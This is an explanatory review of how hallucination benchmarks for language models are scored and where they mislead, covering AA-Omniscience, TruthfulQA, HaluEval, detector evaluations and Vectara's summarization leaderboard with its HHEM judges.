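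Which models score above zero is less certain than the headline suggests. If we treat the questions as a random sample of the facts the test is meant to cover, the standard error of a model's index is about one point. Grok 4's index, calculated from its rounded accuracy and hallucination rate, is almost exactly zero, so a different 6,000 questions could easily have moved it to the other side of zero. Jackson and colleagues ran the test ten times on some models and found that the scores hardly changed, but repeating the same questions can't show how much a score depends on the choice of questions.

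General ability did not predict reliability. MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b scored well on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which then combined ten tests of general ability, but badly on the Omniscience Index. Llama 3.1 405B, an older model from Meta, scored higher on the Omniscience Index than the more capable Kimi K2 Thinking and Grok 4 Fast. Among models with freely downloadable weights, the larger ones answered more questions correctly but did not consistently guess less often.

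The overall index also hides differences between subjects. Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences, GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science. Grok 4 Fast was sixteenth overall but seventh in science. A hospital or law firm that chose a model from the overall ranking could pick the wrong one for its work.

### How the hallucination rate misleads

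Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in April that GPT-5.5, on its "xhigh" setting, had the highest accuracy of any model it had tested (57%) and a hallucination rate of 86%, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The hallucination rate covers only the questions a model did not answer correctly, so GPT-5.5 got about 37% of all questions wrong (86% of the remaining 43%).

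The last three columns of this table follow from the two published percentages. They leave partially correct answers out of the count of attempts.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of attempted answers | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 58% | −6 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 31% | 46% | 5 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 50% | 0 |
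| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% | −10 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 57% | 86% | 37% | 39% | 20 |

Claude 4.5 Haiku has the lowest hallucination rate of the five, but an answer that it does give is the most likely to be wrong. GPT-5.5 has the highest hallucination rate, and its answers are the least likely to be wrong. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, the hallucination rate rose from 81% to 86% while the share of questions answered wrongly fell from 49% to 37%. (The company had changed the judge at some point in the first half of 2026, so the results from before and after may not match exactly.)

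The rate can rise this way because a model that learns more facts has fewer questions left in the denominator. Suppose that, out of every 100 questions, Claude 4.5 Haiku learned the answers to 40 that it used to decline. It would still give 22 wrong answers, but its hallucination rate would rise from 26% to 50%.

At least one writer seems to have confused the denominators. Live in the Future's *GPT-5.5 Tops Every AI Benchmark* reports that the model gives 1.51 confident false answers for every correct one, which is 86 divided by 57. The correct ratio is 37 divided by 57, or about 0.65.

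The rate does measure how a model behaves when it doesn't know the answer. On 100 questions that neither model could answer, GPT-5.5 would give 86 false answers and Claude 4.5 Haiku would give 26, if both behaved as they did on the test. For someone who often asks about obscure subjects, that difference matters more than the accuracy figures.

On these questions, if abstentions score zero, the smaller model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, is not the best option at any penalty. With a penalty of *L* points for each wrong answer, GPT-5.5 scores 57 − 37*L* per 100 questions and Haiku scores 16 − 22*L*. Haiku scores higher than GPT-5.5 only when *L* is above about 2.7. But GPT-5.5's score turns negative at about 1.5 and Haiku's at about 0.7, so a user would then do better to ask neither.

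Abstentions can still be useful if they send the user or the software to look up the answer. Jackson and colleagues suggest that cautious models with little knowledge may suit systems that pass hard questions to other tools. With the benchmark's penalty of one point per wrong answer, Haiku overtakes GPT-5.5 if each declined question leads to a search worth about half a right answer on average.

A very low hallucination rate is no more informative by itself. In September 2026, the lowest rate Artificial Analysis listed was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a small model. A model could reach that rate by declining almost every question, regardless of what it knew.

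The hallucination rate also counts towards the company's best-known ranking, the Intelligence Index, which has included AA-Omniscience since January 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Accuracy makes up 10% of the composite and one minus the hallucination rate another 5%, while the Omniscience Index itself isn't used. This gives developers a reason to care about false answers, but it can also lower a model's score when the model learns more. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right and 25 wrong, and declines five. Its hallucination rate is 25/30, or 83%, and it earns 7.0 points for accuracy and 0.8 for avoiding hallucination. If it then learns the answers to the five questions it declined, it has 75 right and 25 wrong. Its hallucination rate rises to 100%, and its total drops from 7.8 points to 7.5, even though its Omniscience Index rises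 from 45 to 50.

### Silence, the size of the penalty and the choice of questions

The Omniscience Index also has weaknesses, some of which Jackson and colleagues acknowledge. A model that declined every question would score zero, which would have ranked it fourth out of 36 at launch. They reply that no real model came close to declining every question, since the highest rate was 58%.

But a model can raise a negative index without declining every question. A model that gets 20 questions right and 40 wrong out of 100 has an index of −20. If it randomly declined half the questions it would have answered, it would get about 10 right and 20 wrong, and its index would rise to about −10, even though it would be no better at recognising what it knows. At launch, 33 of the 36 models had indexes of zero or less, so nearly all of them could have answered less often at random without lowering their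 scores, and most could have raised them. A higher index may therefore partly reflect answering less often rather than better judgement about when to answer. The share of attempted answers that are wrong helps separate the two, because declining at random leaves it unchanged.

The equal penalty is also a choice. Jackson and colleagues mention that a future version could subtract half a point for a wrong answer. On the launch figures, Claude 4.1 Opus would then score about 21, Grok 4 about 19, GPT-5 about 14 and Claude 4.5 Haiku about 5. All four would be above zero, and GPT-5 would move ahead of Haiku. In medicine or law, where a false answer can do far more harm than a right one does good, a penalty well above one point would be easier to defend. No single penalty suits every use, so publishing the shares of questions each model gets right, gets wrong and declines would be more helpful,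 as users could then apply their own.

Jackson and colleagues tested each question on models from many leading developers and used the results to keep the set difficult. Artificial Analysis announced that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly, but that result is for questions chosen to be hard for them. On easier questions, more models would have scored above zero.

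This kind of filter can also distort comparisons over time. Some questions survive partly because the models used as filters happened to miss them, and those models would probably do a little better on fresh questions of the same difficulty. Later models don't have that disadvantage, so part of their lead may come from the filter. Jackson and colleagues also note that GPT-5 wrote the questions, so the phrasing may suit other models in the same family. They propose using several models to write future questions.

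The penalty also doubles the effect of faulty reference answers on a model's score. If 1% of the references were wrong, a model that gave the true answer to every question would lose two points on the index, compared with one point of accuracy.

### Version 1.1 and the leaderboard in late 2026

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the original question set with version 1.1. It cut the set from 6,000 questions to 3,000 by removing those that had become too easy and the 600 it had published for developers in 2025. It added new questions and corrected some existing ones that were ambiguous or contained errors. The company now calls the index the "Net Score" and warns that results from the two versions are not directly comparable.

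In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the judge again, replacing Gemini 3 Flash Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. It changed the judges for two other tests at the same time and reported that most models' Intelligence Index scores moved by less than a point. This is weak evidence that AA-Omniscience scores stayed stable, because the test then made up only 12% of the index. A five-point change in a model's accuracy on AA-Omniscience would have moved its index score by only 0.4 points.

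At the start of November 2026, a different model led on each of the three measures on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest Net Score, 54, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%.

Fable 5.1's accuracy and Net Score together imply that it got about 22% of questions wrong, which makes its hallucination rate roughly 69%. A similar calculation shows that Gemini 4 Carbon got about 59% right and only 5% wrong. Fable 5.1 is therefore better only if the harm from a wrong answer is less than about half the benefit of a right one. Gemini 4 Argon was not among the top three on Net Score, so it must have answered fewer than half the questions correctly. It rarely gave a false answer, but users would often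 have to find the correct answer elsewhere.

The best score has risen from 4.8 to 54 in a year. Nobody can say exactly how much of that gain comes from better models and how much from the changed test, but the test did not become easier overall. Artificial Analysis reports that most models score lower on version 1.1 than on the original, which it attributes to the removal of easy questions. Claude 4.1 Opus got 36% of the old questions right and about 31% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon improves on both measures that the index rewards, getting more right and far fewer wrong on a set that is harder for most models.

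Full abstention is also no longer competitive with the top models, since it would now leave a model 54 points behind the leader. With half as many questions, however, small gaps are less reliable. The two-point gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 is about one standard error, if we treat their answers as independent.

The new version has its own set of public questions. Across 86 models at launch, scores on the public and private questions differed by an average of only 0.2 points, which shows that the public questions are a fair sample. This comparison can't show whether developers will train on the public questions, since they had just been released. If a model later scores much higher on the public questions than on the private ones, contamination will be a likely cause.

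## TruthfulQA and HaluEval: tests that can be passed from surface cues

On SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience, a model has to write its own answer. On many other tests, it picks the true answer from several candidates or judges whether a given answer is false. These tests are easy to mark, but if the true and false answers differ in style, a model may be able to tell them apart without knowing the facts. For instance, true answers might usually be shorter or more often begin with "No". TruthfulQA and HaluEval, two widely used tests for falsehoods, both have this fault.

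### Questions built around misconceptions

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) tests whether models repeat the many misconceptions in the human writing they learn from. It has 817 questions that some people get wrong because of a common misconception, in 38 categories including health, law, finance and politics. In the first results, from 2021, the best model was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful.

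That pattern has since reversed. In *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) reported that the most capable models now often score highest, and that the best one they tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably close to human level.

In the main version of TruthfulQA, models answer in their own words. The designers wrote several true and false reference answers for each question, many of them paraphrases of one another, to help graders recognise different phrasings. The multiple-choice version reuses these answers, usually pairing one true answer with four or five false ones. Originally, researchers measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately and took the most probable as its choice, so the model never compared the options. Later it became common to show a model all the options at once, which lets it use differences between them as clues.

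### Passing the test without the question

*Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) estimates how much those clues help. Alex Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, did the analysis with Mark Kurzeja as part of a Google DeepMind project. They studied 256 of the multiple-choice questions and found two rules for choosing an answer that work with the question hidden.

One rule is to discard any answer that would make another answer true as well, since only one option can be correct. For the question "Can water be turned into wine?", the options are that it can't, that miracles allow it, that Jesus did it, and that it can. If either of the middle two were true, "it can" would also be true, so both must be wrong, which leaves two of the four options.

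The other rule is to pick the odd one out. One question asks what happens if you stare at your own reflection in a lake. Five of the six options say that you will fall in, drown, die or fall in love with yourself, and the sixth, which is correct, says that nothing happens. False answers often resemble each other because the designers wrote several versions of the same misconception.

Random guessing would get 22.4% of the questions right. Turner and Kurzeja estimated that always picking the odd one out would get 73%, and that using whichever rule left fewer options would get 79.6%. GPT-4, which was given the questions, scored 60% when OpenAI released it in 2023.

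The 79.6% figure depends on Turner's labels for which answers were odd or implied other answers, and he later warned that a logical error may have made it slightly too high. Gemini 1.5 Pro's result is better evidence. It applied the rules after seeing only the options and scored 66.6%, about three times the rate for random guessing.

### The revised test and its own shortcuts

The TruthfulQA team responded to a draft of this analysis with a binary version that has one true and one false answer per question. They chose the false answers by hand to express the misconception and, where possible, to match the true answer in format and length. Evans and colleagues recommended the new version but argued that earlier results were probably still valid, because models performed similarly on both versions. Nearly all models scored higher on the binary one. If models had been using the extra options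 as clues, the capable ones should have scored higher on the old version.

The binary version is also easier to guess, which weakens that argument. Suppose a model knows the answer to 60% of the questions and guesses the rest. It should get 80% on the binary version and about 69% on the old one. Shortcuts could therefore raise its old score by as much as 11 points without exceeding its binary score. The comparison is good evidence against heavy use of shortcuts, but not against moderate use.

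The binary version also has shortcuts. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the true answer without seeing the question. It was right on 83% of the pairs it had not seen in training.

Some of that 83% may come from knowledge rather than style. Anyone who reads "Yes, Jesus turned water into wine" can guess the question, and a language model may know enough to judge the statement without it. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) ruled this out with a classifier that receives only six numbers for each answer: whether it opens with a negation, how many negations it contains, how much it hedges, how many words it has, how long they are on average, and how varied they are. The classifier still got 68.9% right, compared with 50% for guessing.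 Negation helped most, since 25% of the true answers open with one, compared with 6% of the false ones.

Namjoo and colleagues point out that 68.9% is higher than the best score on one public TruthfulQA leaderboard in May 2026. But that best score came from Granite 3.3 8B, a small model, so the leaderboard can't have included good results from the strongest models.

TruthfulQA tests misconceptions, and the truth about a misconception is often that it's false. A negative answer is therefore often appropriate, as Namjoo and colleagues accept. But a model that denies whatever it is asked about would then look truthful, even though it would do badly wherever the right answer is yes.

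To test whether classifiers learn such habits, the team created 131 new pairs in which the false answer had the negation, hedging and length typical of TruthfulQA's true answers, while the true answer was a plain statement. They then trained nine classifiers on TruthfulQA, each using a different language or embedding model to represent the text. The one that used Llama-3.2-3B was right on only 26.7% of the new pairs, well below the 50% expected from guessing. It got 63.4% on ordinary factual questions, whose answers followed no such pattern.

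Namjoo and colleagues also released a cleaned version of the test. Their program repeatedly removes the pair that most reinforces the overall difference in style and retrains the six-number classifier, until the classifier does little better than chance. It then restores any pairs it can without raising the classifier's score above that level. This left 476 of the 790 pairs. Training on the cleaned set significantly improved five of the nine classifiers on the reversed pairs, although the one using Llama-3.2-3B still scored only 45.0%.

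### HaluEval: false answers written to order

HaluEval, which Junyi Li and colleagues introduced in 2023, tests whether a model can recognise hallucinations in text that another model wrote. In its question-answering part, the model receives background information, a question and a candidate answer, and judges whether the answer is a hallucination. Half of the 20,000 candidates are true, and the other half are false answers that the designers prompted ChatGPT to write.

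In HaluEval's question-answering data, the false answers average 11.2 words and the true ones 2.3. Turner and Kurzeja found that labeling every answer longer than 27 characters false would be right 93.3% of the time. GPT-3.5, which was given the question and the background information, was right 62.6% of the time.

*A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs* (Marín, 2026) argues that detectors can exploit more than length. When a model writes falsehoods on request, the text carries traces of the instruction, so a detector can succeed by recognising those traces instead of the falsehoods. Marín instead had a person answer 212 questions from memory without knowing the answers, and matched each false answer to a true one of similar length. But all the false answers came from one person, so a detector could learn that person's style instead.

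Other benchmarks have inherited the fault. According to Namjoo and colleagues, 10,000 of HaluBench's 14,900 test items are copied from HaluEval. On those items, their six-number classifier had an AUC of 0.971, though it never saw the questions or the background information. AUC is the probability that the classifier rates a randomly chosen false answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen true one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

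### How the same detector does on natural errors

Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, compared HaluEval with two benchmarks whose hallucinations arose when models were trying to answer correctly. These were RAGTruth, which contains answers that models wrote from web documents, and TRIVIA+, which the team built. For each benchmark, they trained a separate detector based on Mistral 7B and tested it on unseen items.

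Their main measure was F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the detector's alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of all hallucinations that it catches. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| | HaluEval | RAGTruth | TRIVIA+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained detector, precision | 99.9% | 64.4% | 58.1% |
| Trained detector, recall | 99.3% | 70.0% | 77.2% |
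| Trained detector, F1 | 99.6% | 67.1% | 66.3% |
| Trained detector, AUC | 0.999 | 0.871 | 0.777 |
| Untrained model judge, F1 | 82.5% | 61.7% | 69.4% |

(A caption in the paper gives the detector's F1 on natural hallucinations as 66–69%, but 67.1% is the highest value in its table of results.)

F1 scores from different benchmarks are not directly comparable, because F1 depends on how common hallucinations are. A detector that flagged every answer would get 67% on HaluEval, where half the answers are false, but only about 52% on TRIVIA+, where 35% are. AUC doesn't depend on how common hallucinations are, and it falls too, so the drop is real. Chen and colleagues chose the detector's cut-off to maximise F1 on the test items, so all three of its F1 scores are probably a little too high.

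The natural benchmarks may also be harder for other reasons. Document length explains only a small part of the gap. TRIVIA+ source documents average 9,300 characters, compared with 344 in HaluEval, but when Chen and colleagues looked only at TRIVIA+ documents under 1,000 characters, the detector's F1 was still just 72.5%. The labels are also less certain. Human annotators often disagreed about TRIVIA+, and even a perfect detector would lose points wherever the final label was wrong.

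Some of HaluEval's labels are also wrong. Chen and colleagues note that a model told to hallucinate sometimes gives a true answer, which is still labelled "false". A detector that checked the facts would disagree with such labels, so a near-perfect score on HaluEval is a reason to suspect that the detector is recognising the style of prompted text instead.

The results of the untrained judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a written prompt, add to that suspicion. The trained detector scored 17 points higher than the judge on HaluEval but three points lower on TRIVIA+. The judge's accuracy on HaluEval was 81.5%, lower than that of the 27-character rule. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, so these results can't show how well the best current models detect hallucinations.

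In a master's thesis, *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs*, Preiß (2025) built detectors that read a model's internal activity. They reached an F1 of up to 82% on HaluEval, but detectors trained on one benchmark did not generalize to others. They may have learned the style of the benchmark, though differences in the kinds of error each benchmark contains could also explain the result.

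### TRIVIA+ and its seven criteria

TRIVIA+ contains 3,224 answers that three models wrote from source documents. Trained annotators labelled each sentence, and up to six people voted when the annotators disagreed. An answer counts as unfaithful if any sentence contradicts the document or makes a claim the document doesn't cover.

Chen and colleagues designed it to meet seven criteria. Hallucinations should occur naturally, and people should verify the test labels. Source documents should be long, as they often are in practice. The training labels should contain realistic mistakes, because developers seldom have perfect ones. The benchmark should include both contradictions and unsupported claims, and its answers should come from several models and several subject areas. None of the 23 earlier benchmarks they reviewed met all seven criteria.

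TRIVIA+ has its own bias because the team, to find enough hallucinations, selected questions on which one model's answer shared few words with the reference answer. They acknowledge that this may leave out subtle errors, such as an answer that repeats most of the reference but changes a date. The seven criteria also don't include a check for surface cues, even though natural hallucinations can have them.

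### When the labels depend on wording

A detector can also benefit from a shortcut in the labels. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) examines methods that estimate whether an answer is false from the model's word probabilities, its internal activity or the variation among repeated answers. To test such a method, researchers need to know which answers are false, and many have used ROUGE to decide, a word-overlap score that its designer intended for summaries. Suppose the reference answer has *m* words, the model's answer has *n*, and the longest sequence of words that appears in both in the same order has *k*. The common version, ROUGE-L, is then

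ROUGE-L = 2*k* / (*m* + *n*)

By convention, an answer that scores below 0.3 counts as a hallucination. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "The capital of France is Paris" scores 2/7, or 0.29, and counts as a hallucination. If the reference is "4 May 1990", the answer "4 May 1991" scores 0.67 and counts as true.

The team collected answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, two small open models, and labelled each answer twice, once with ROUGE and once with a model judge that compared its meaning with the reference. People who checked 200 of the answers agreed with 74% of the judge's "false" labels but only 40% of ROUGE's. The sample deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so these rates don't apply to ordinary answers, but they show that the judge was more reliable than ROUGE when the two disagreed.

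With the judge's labels, some detection methods scored much worse. Perplexity, which measures how improbable a model's words are according to its own predictions, dropped the most. On Mistral's answers to real Google queries, its AUC fell from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop, but that figure divides the change by the lower value. Dividing by the starting value, as is usual, gives 31%. Since an AUC of 0.5 is chance, the method lost about three quarters of its apparent advantage over chance.

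Other methods kept most of their performance. For example, the average score for semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning, fell from 0.782 to 0.712 for Mistral and rose slightly for Llama.

Answer length explains much of the inflation. ROUGE tends to mark long answers as false, and several detection methods give higher scores to longer answers, so a method that mostly measures length will seem to detect false answers. When the researchers repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers four times, the AUC under ROUGE labels rose from 0.852 to 0.964 on the same queries.

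They then tried length alone as a detector, using the judge's labels. The table gives the average AUC over three question sets, with five example answers in the prompt.

| Method | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| EigenScore (internal activity) | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length of repeated answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |

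For Mistral, average length beat every method except semantic entropy. Nobody asked the models for false answers here, as HaluEval did, so length may be a real warning sign. *The Illusion of Progress* suggests that models elaborate when they are wrong and that one error leads to another. But a detector that relies on length will wrongly flag long, correct answers. The team also counted refusals as hallucinations, so a method earned credit for flagging an honest refusal.

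### Withholding part of the input

Test designers can check for shortcuts before they publish. They train a simple baseline on some of the items and test it on the rest, giving it only part of each item, such as the answers without the question, the lengths of the answers, or a question about an image without the image. The baseline lacks the information that the task is supposed to require, so it should score close to chance unless the test has shortcuts.

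In 2018, researchers had already applied this check to SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. A classifier that saw only the second sentence chose the correct one of three labels about 67% of the time.

Chance differs between tests, so it helps to calculate how far the baseline gets from chance towards a perfect score:

(accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

| Test | What the baseline sees | Chance | Accuracy | Share of the distance |
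|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, original multiple choice | Options | 22.4% | 66.6% | 57% |
| TruthfulQA, binary | Both answers | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA, binary | Six style features | 50% | 68.9% | 38% |
| HaluEval, question answering | Answer length | 50% | 93.3% | 87% |
| MMLU | Options | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro | Options | 10% | 41% | 34% |

The last two rows come from Chandak and colleagues. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, with ten options instead of four. Its designers used GPT-4 Turbo to write the extra wrong options. The baseline's accuracy rose slightly, even though more options should make guessing harder. As with HaluEval, falsehoods that a model was asked to write may be easy to recognise.

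A high baseline score shows that a shortcut exists, but not that a particular model uses it. Chandak and colleagues trained their baseline to find shortcuts, and a model given the whole question may not use them. Without that training, the same Qwen3-4B model scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone.

A low score doesn't prove that a test is free of shortcuts, because a stronger baseline might find some. For example, other researchers had filtered HellaSwag, an older multiple-choice test, to produce GoldenSwag. Models prompted with only the options did worse on GoldenSwag than on the original, but the baseline that Chandak and colleagues trained did better, scoring 93% compared with 87%. The cleaned TruthfulQA could have the same weakness, since it was made by removing pairs until one particular classifier failed.

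Chandak and colleagues would remove the answer options, which the main version of TruthfulQA never had. In their method, answer matching, a model judges whether a free answer matches the reference, as on SimpleQA. On difficult mathematics problems, they compared answer matching and multiple choice with a program that checks free answers by fixed rules. Agreement with the program was 0.97 for answer matching and 0.26 for multiple choice, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In 85% of the cases where multiple choice disagreed with the program, the model had chosen the right option but got the problem wrong when it had to produce the answer itself. Answer matching requires questions specific enough to have a single correct answer, so designers would have to rewrite or drop many existing multiple-choice items.

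## Vectara's summarization leaderboard: easy documents and automatic judges

Answer matching doesn't suit summaries, because a news article can be summarized well in many ways. A grader has to check whether a summary is faithful to the article, and doing that by hand is slow and expensive. For years researchers instead measured word overlap with a human-written reference summary. In 2023 Vectara, a company that sells software for answering questions from documents, began ranking language models on their summaries, with a separate trained model as the judge. Within two years the best models on its leaderboard had hallucination rates below 1%, partly because the documents were easy and partly because the judge missed errors.

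### Word overlap and a false name

Suppose the reference summary is "The city council approved the new bridge on Monday. Mayor Lopez said work would begin in June." One model copies it exactly but changes Lopez to Perez. Sixteen of the 17 words match in order, so its ROUGE-L score is 2 × 16 / (17 + 17) = 0.94, close to the maximum of 1.

Another model generates "Councillors voted for the bridge on Monday, and construction starts in June, according to Mayor Lopez." This is all true, but the longest sequence of words it shares with the reference is only six words long, so it scores 2 × 6 / (17 + 16) = 0.36.

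ROUGE-L gives every word the same weight, so a wrong name lowers the score no more than a harmless synonym does. The formula also doesn't use the source article, so a summary loses points for mentioning something the reference omits, whether or not the article supports it.

### A trained judge and short documents

Vectara's judge, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), is a small classifier that scores a summary against its source document from 0 (probably a hallucination) to 1 (consistent with the document). For the November 2023 edition of its *Hallucination Leaderboard*, Vectara gave 12 models 1,000 short documents, mostly news stories from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, and asked for a concise summary of each based only on the passage. It then scored the summaries of the 831 documents that every model had summarized. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries that HHEM flags,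 regardless of how many errors each one contains.

The documents gave models few chances to go wrong. Their median length was about 217 words, and a quarter had 42 words or fewer, according to *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025). GPT-4's summaries averaged 81 words, more than a third of the median document's length. A model could do well by copying sentences. Vectara and Tamber's team both accept that a model that only copied would have no hallucinations, but they reply that they are measuring faithfulness, not summary quality.

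In 2023 Vectara defended using a model as judge by arguing that human grading would be out of date as soon as new models appeared, and that other people couldn't repeat it. It also argued that detecting hallucinations is much easier than avoiding them, and that a model can replace human graders as long as its ratings correlate highly with theirs. Nobody had yet compared HHEM's ratings with human ratings on summaries by the newer models that later led the ranking.

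### One set of summaries, two judges

GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest hallucination rate on Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* in November 2023, at 3.0%. The benchmark was saturated by the August 2025 edition, when 25 models had rates below 2% and the best, AntGroup's Finix-S1-32B, had a rate of 0.6%. On 831 documents, a rate of 1% means about eight flagged summaries, so one or two summaries could change a model's place near the top.

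Some of the fall came from a new judge, since Vectara had replaced HHEM between the two editions. Six of the original models appear in both editions with the same answer rates and average summary lengths that match to a tenth of a word, so Vectara almost certainly rescored the old summaries.

| Model | First judge, November 2023 | HHEM-2.1, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.0% | 1.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.5% | 1.9% |
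| Llama 2 70B | 5.1% | 5.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 5.9% | 10.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 5.6% | 11.3% |
| Claude 2 | 8.5% | 17.4% |

GPT-4's hallucination rate fell by 1.2 points, although its summaries probably hadn't changed. That drop is half the 2.4 points by which the leaderboard's best rate improved. Claude 2's rate doubled. The order of the six models hardly changed, but their rates depended heavily on the judge.

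The first judge had clear faults. Vectara's *HHEM 2.1*, the post that announced its replacement, includes a summary of the film *Boyhood* that names a director and two writers, none of whom the source passage mentions. The old judge scored this summary 0.98 and the new one scored it 0.26. The old judge could also handle only 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time. At about 1.3 tokens per word, at least a quarter of the articles exceeded that limit even before the summary was added.

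### The harder test of late 2025

Vectara replaced the documents in late 2025 because the leading models had become hard to tell apart. The new set has more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, on subjects such as law, medicine, finance and technology. Roughly half are complex texts, such as a reference manual for an electronic device. The new prompt forbids inference and outside knowledge, limits the summary to a fifth of the length of the original, and gives the model a sentence to use if it declines. HHEM is still the judge, and a summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. Refusals don't count towards the hallucination rate, so Vectara also publishes the share of articles each model summarized.

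| Model | Old documents, August 2025 | New documents, at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5 | 1.4% (high reasoning), 4.9% (minimal) | above 10% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.4% | above 10% |
| Grok 4 | 4.8% | above 10% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14.3% (7.7% for a later version, R1-0528) | above 10% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, rose from 44th in August to first. GPT-5 on high reasoning had been 13th. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also had a rate above 10%. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had just released, had a rate of 13.6% and missed the top 25. These are launch results, and all these models are older than those that now lead AA-Omniscience.

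The jump suggests that the old documents were easy. Within the new set, where the judge and prompt stay the same, Vectara found higher hallucination rates on complex articles than on simple ones, and generally on longer articles too. But HHEM might also wrongly flag more summaries of long technical texts, and the launch post reports no human check of its judgments on the new articles.

The leader's result limits how much of the jump false alarms can explain. HHEM flagged only 3.3% of the summaries by Flash-Lite, the leader, so at most 3.3% were false alarms. False alarms could account for most of GPT-5's rate only if GPT-5's way of writing triggered them much more often.

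### What people found in the old documents

*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) tests the other explanation, that the judge missed errors. Bao, Li and colleagues chose 66 passages on which automatic detectors often disagreed, and had 11 annotators mark hallucinations in ten models' summaries of each passage, taken from the old leaderboard. At least two annotators read each summary independently, then discussed their differences.

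The annotators used three labels. An "unwanted" hallucination contradicts the passage or adds a claim that neither the passage nor general knowledge supports. A "benign" one is missing from the passage but true or sensible, and a "questionable" one is one that reasonable people could disagree about. Even experts missed errors at first. In the first round, agreement between annotators could be as low as zero on a scale where 1 is perfect. After discussion, it was 0.75 for telling unwanted hallucinations from faithful summaries, but only 0.58 when questionable cases formed a separate class.

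Bao and colleagues then compared detectors with the human labels, using balanced accuracy. This measure averages the share of hallucinated summaries that a detector flags and the share of faithful ones that it passes, so random guessing scores 50%. HHEM-2.1 scored 55.7%, its freely downloadable version 51.4%, and the best detector, GPT-4 Turbo with a written prompt, 57.7%.

These scores understate how well detectors do in general, because Bao and colleagues favored summaries on which five detectors disagreed, so some of the detectors had to be wrong. Tamber and colleagues therefore also tested detectors on three other human-labelled collections. The downloadable HHEM scored 76.6% on a collection of summaries by models from before ChatGPT, but only 64.4% on a collection by models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, even though Vectara had trained it partly on data from the latter. The best detector,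 GPT-4o, averaged 77.4% over all four collections.

*FaithBench* also gives a minimum for the number of hallucinations the leaderboard missed. The annotators found unwanted hallucinations in 39.3% of GPT-4o's summaries, or roughly 25 of them. Even if GPT-4o had summarized every other document perfectly, its error rate on 1,000 documents would be about 2.5%. The August 2025 leaderboard gave it 1.5%, so HHEM must have missed at least ten of its errors. The annotators' labels are strict, because a summary counted as having an unwanted hallucination if a single annotator marked one. This calculation can't show whether HHEM missed errors by models with much higher published rates, such as Mistral 7B with 9.5%.

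The low early rates therefore had both causes. Nobody can say exactly how much each contributed, because people have labelled only a small share of the old documents, chosen because they were difficult.

### Giving the judge marked examples

Tamber and colleagues tried to improve the judge by showing it how people had marked other summaries of the same article. Their method, FaithJudge, gives OpenAI's o3-mini-high the article and nine summaries from *FaithBench*, with notes on what was wrong with each, and has it judge the tenth. If one of the nine confused two people in the article, for example, the judge can look for the same mistake in the tenth.

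FaithJudge raised balanced accuracy to 84.0%, from 68.8% for the same model with the best ordinary prompt. It still missed 74 of 396 summaries with unwanted hallucinations (19%) and wrongly flagged 27 of 203 faithful ones (13%). Those figures exclude benign and questionable cases, and FaithJudge passed 50 of the 84 benign ones. Tamber and colleagues noticed mistakes in the human labels, so some of FaithJudge's apparent errors may be correct judgments.

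FaithJudge's results also suggest that the old leaderboard's top rates were too low. It flagged 21 of Gemini 2.0 Flash's summaries of 72 of the old articles. It wrongly flags 13% of faithful summaries, so at most about ten of the 21 should be false alarms. The remaining 11 would exceed the seven or so that a rate of 0.7% implies for the whole set of 1,000.

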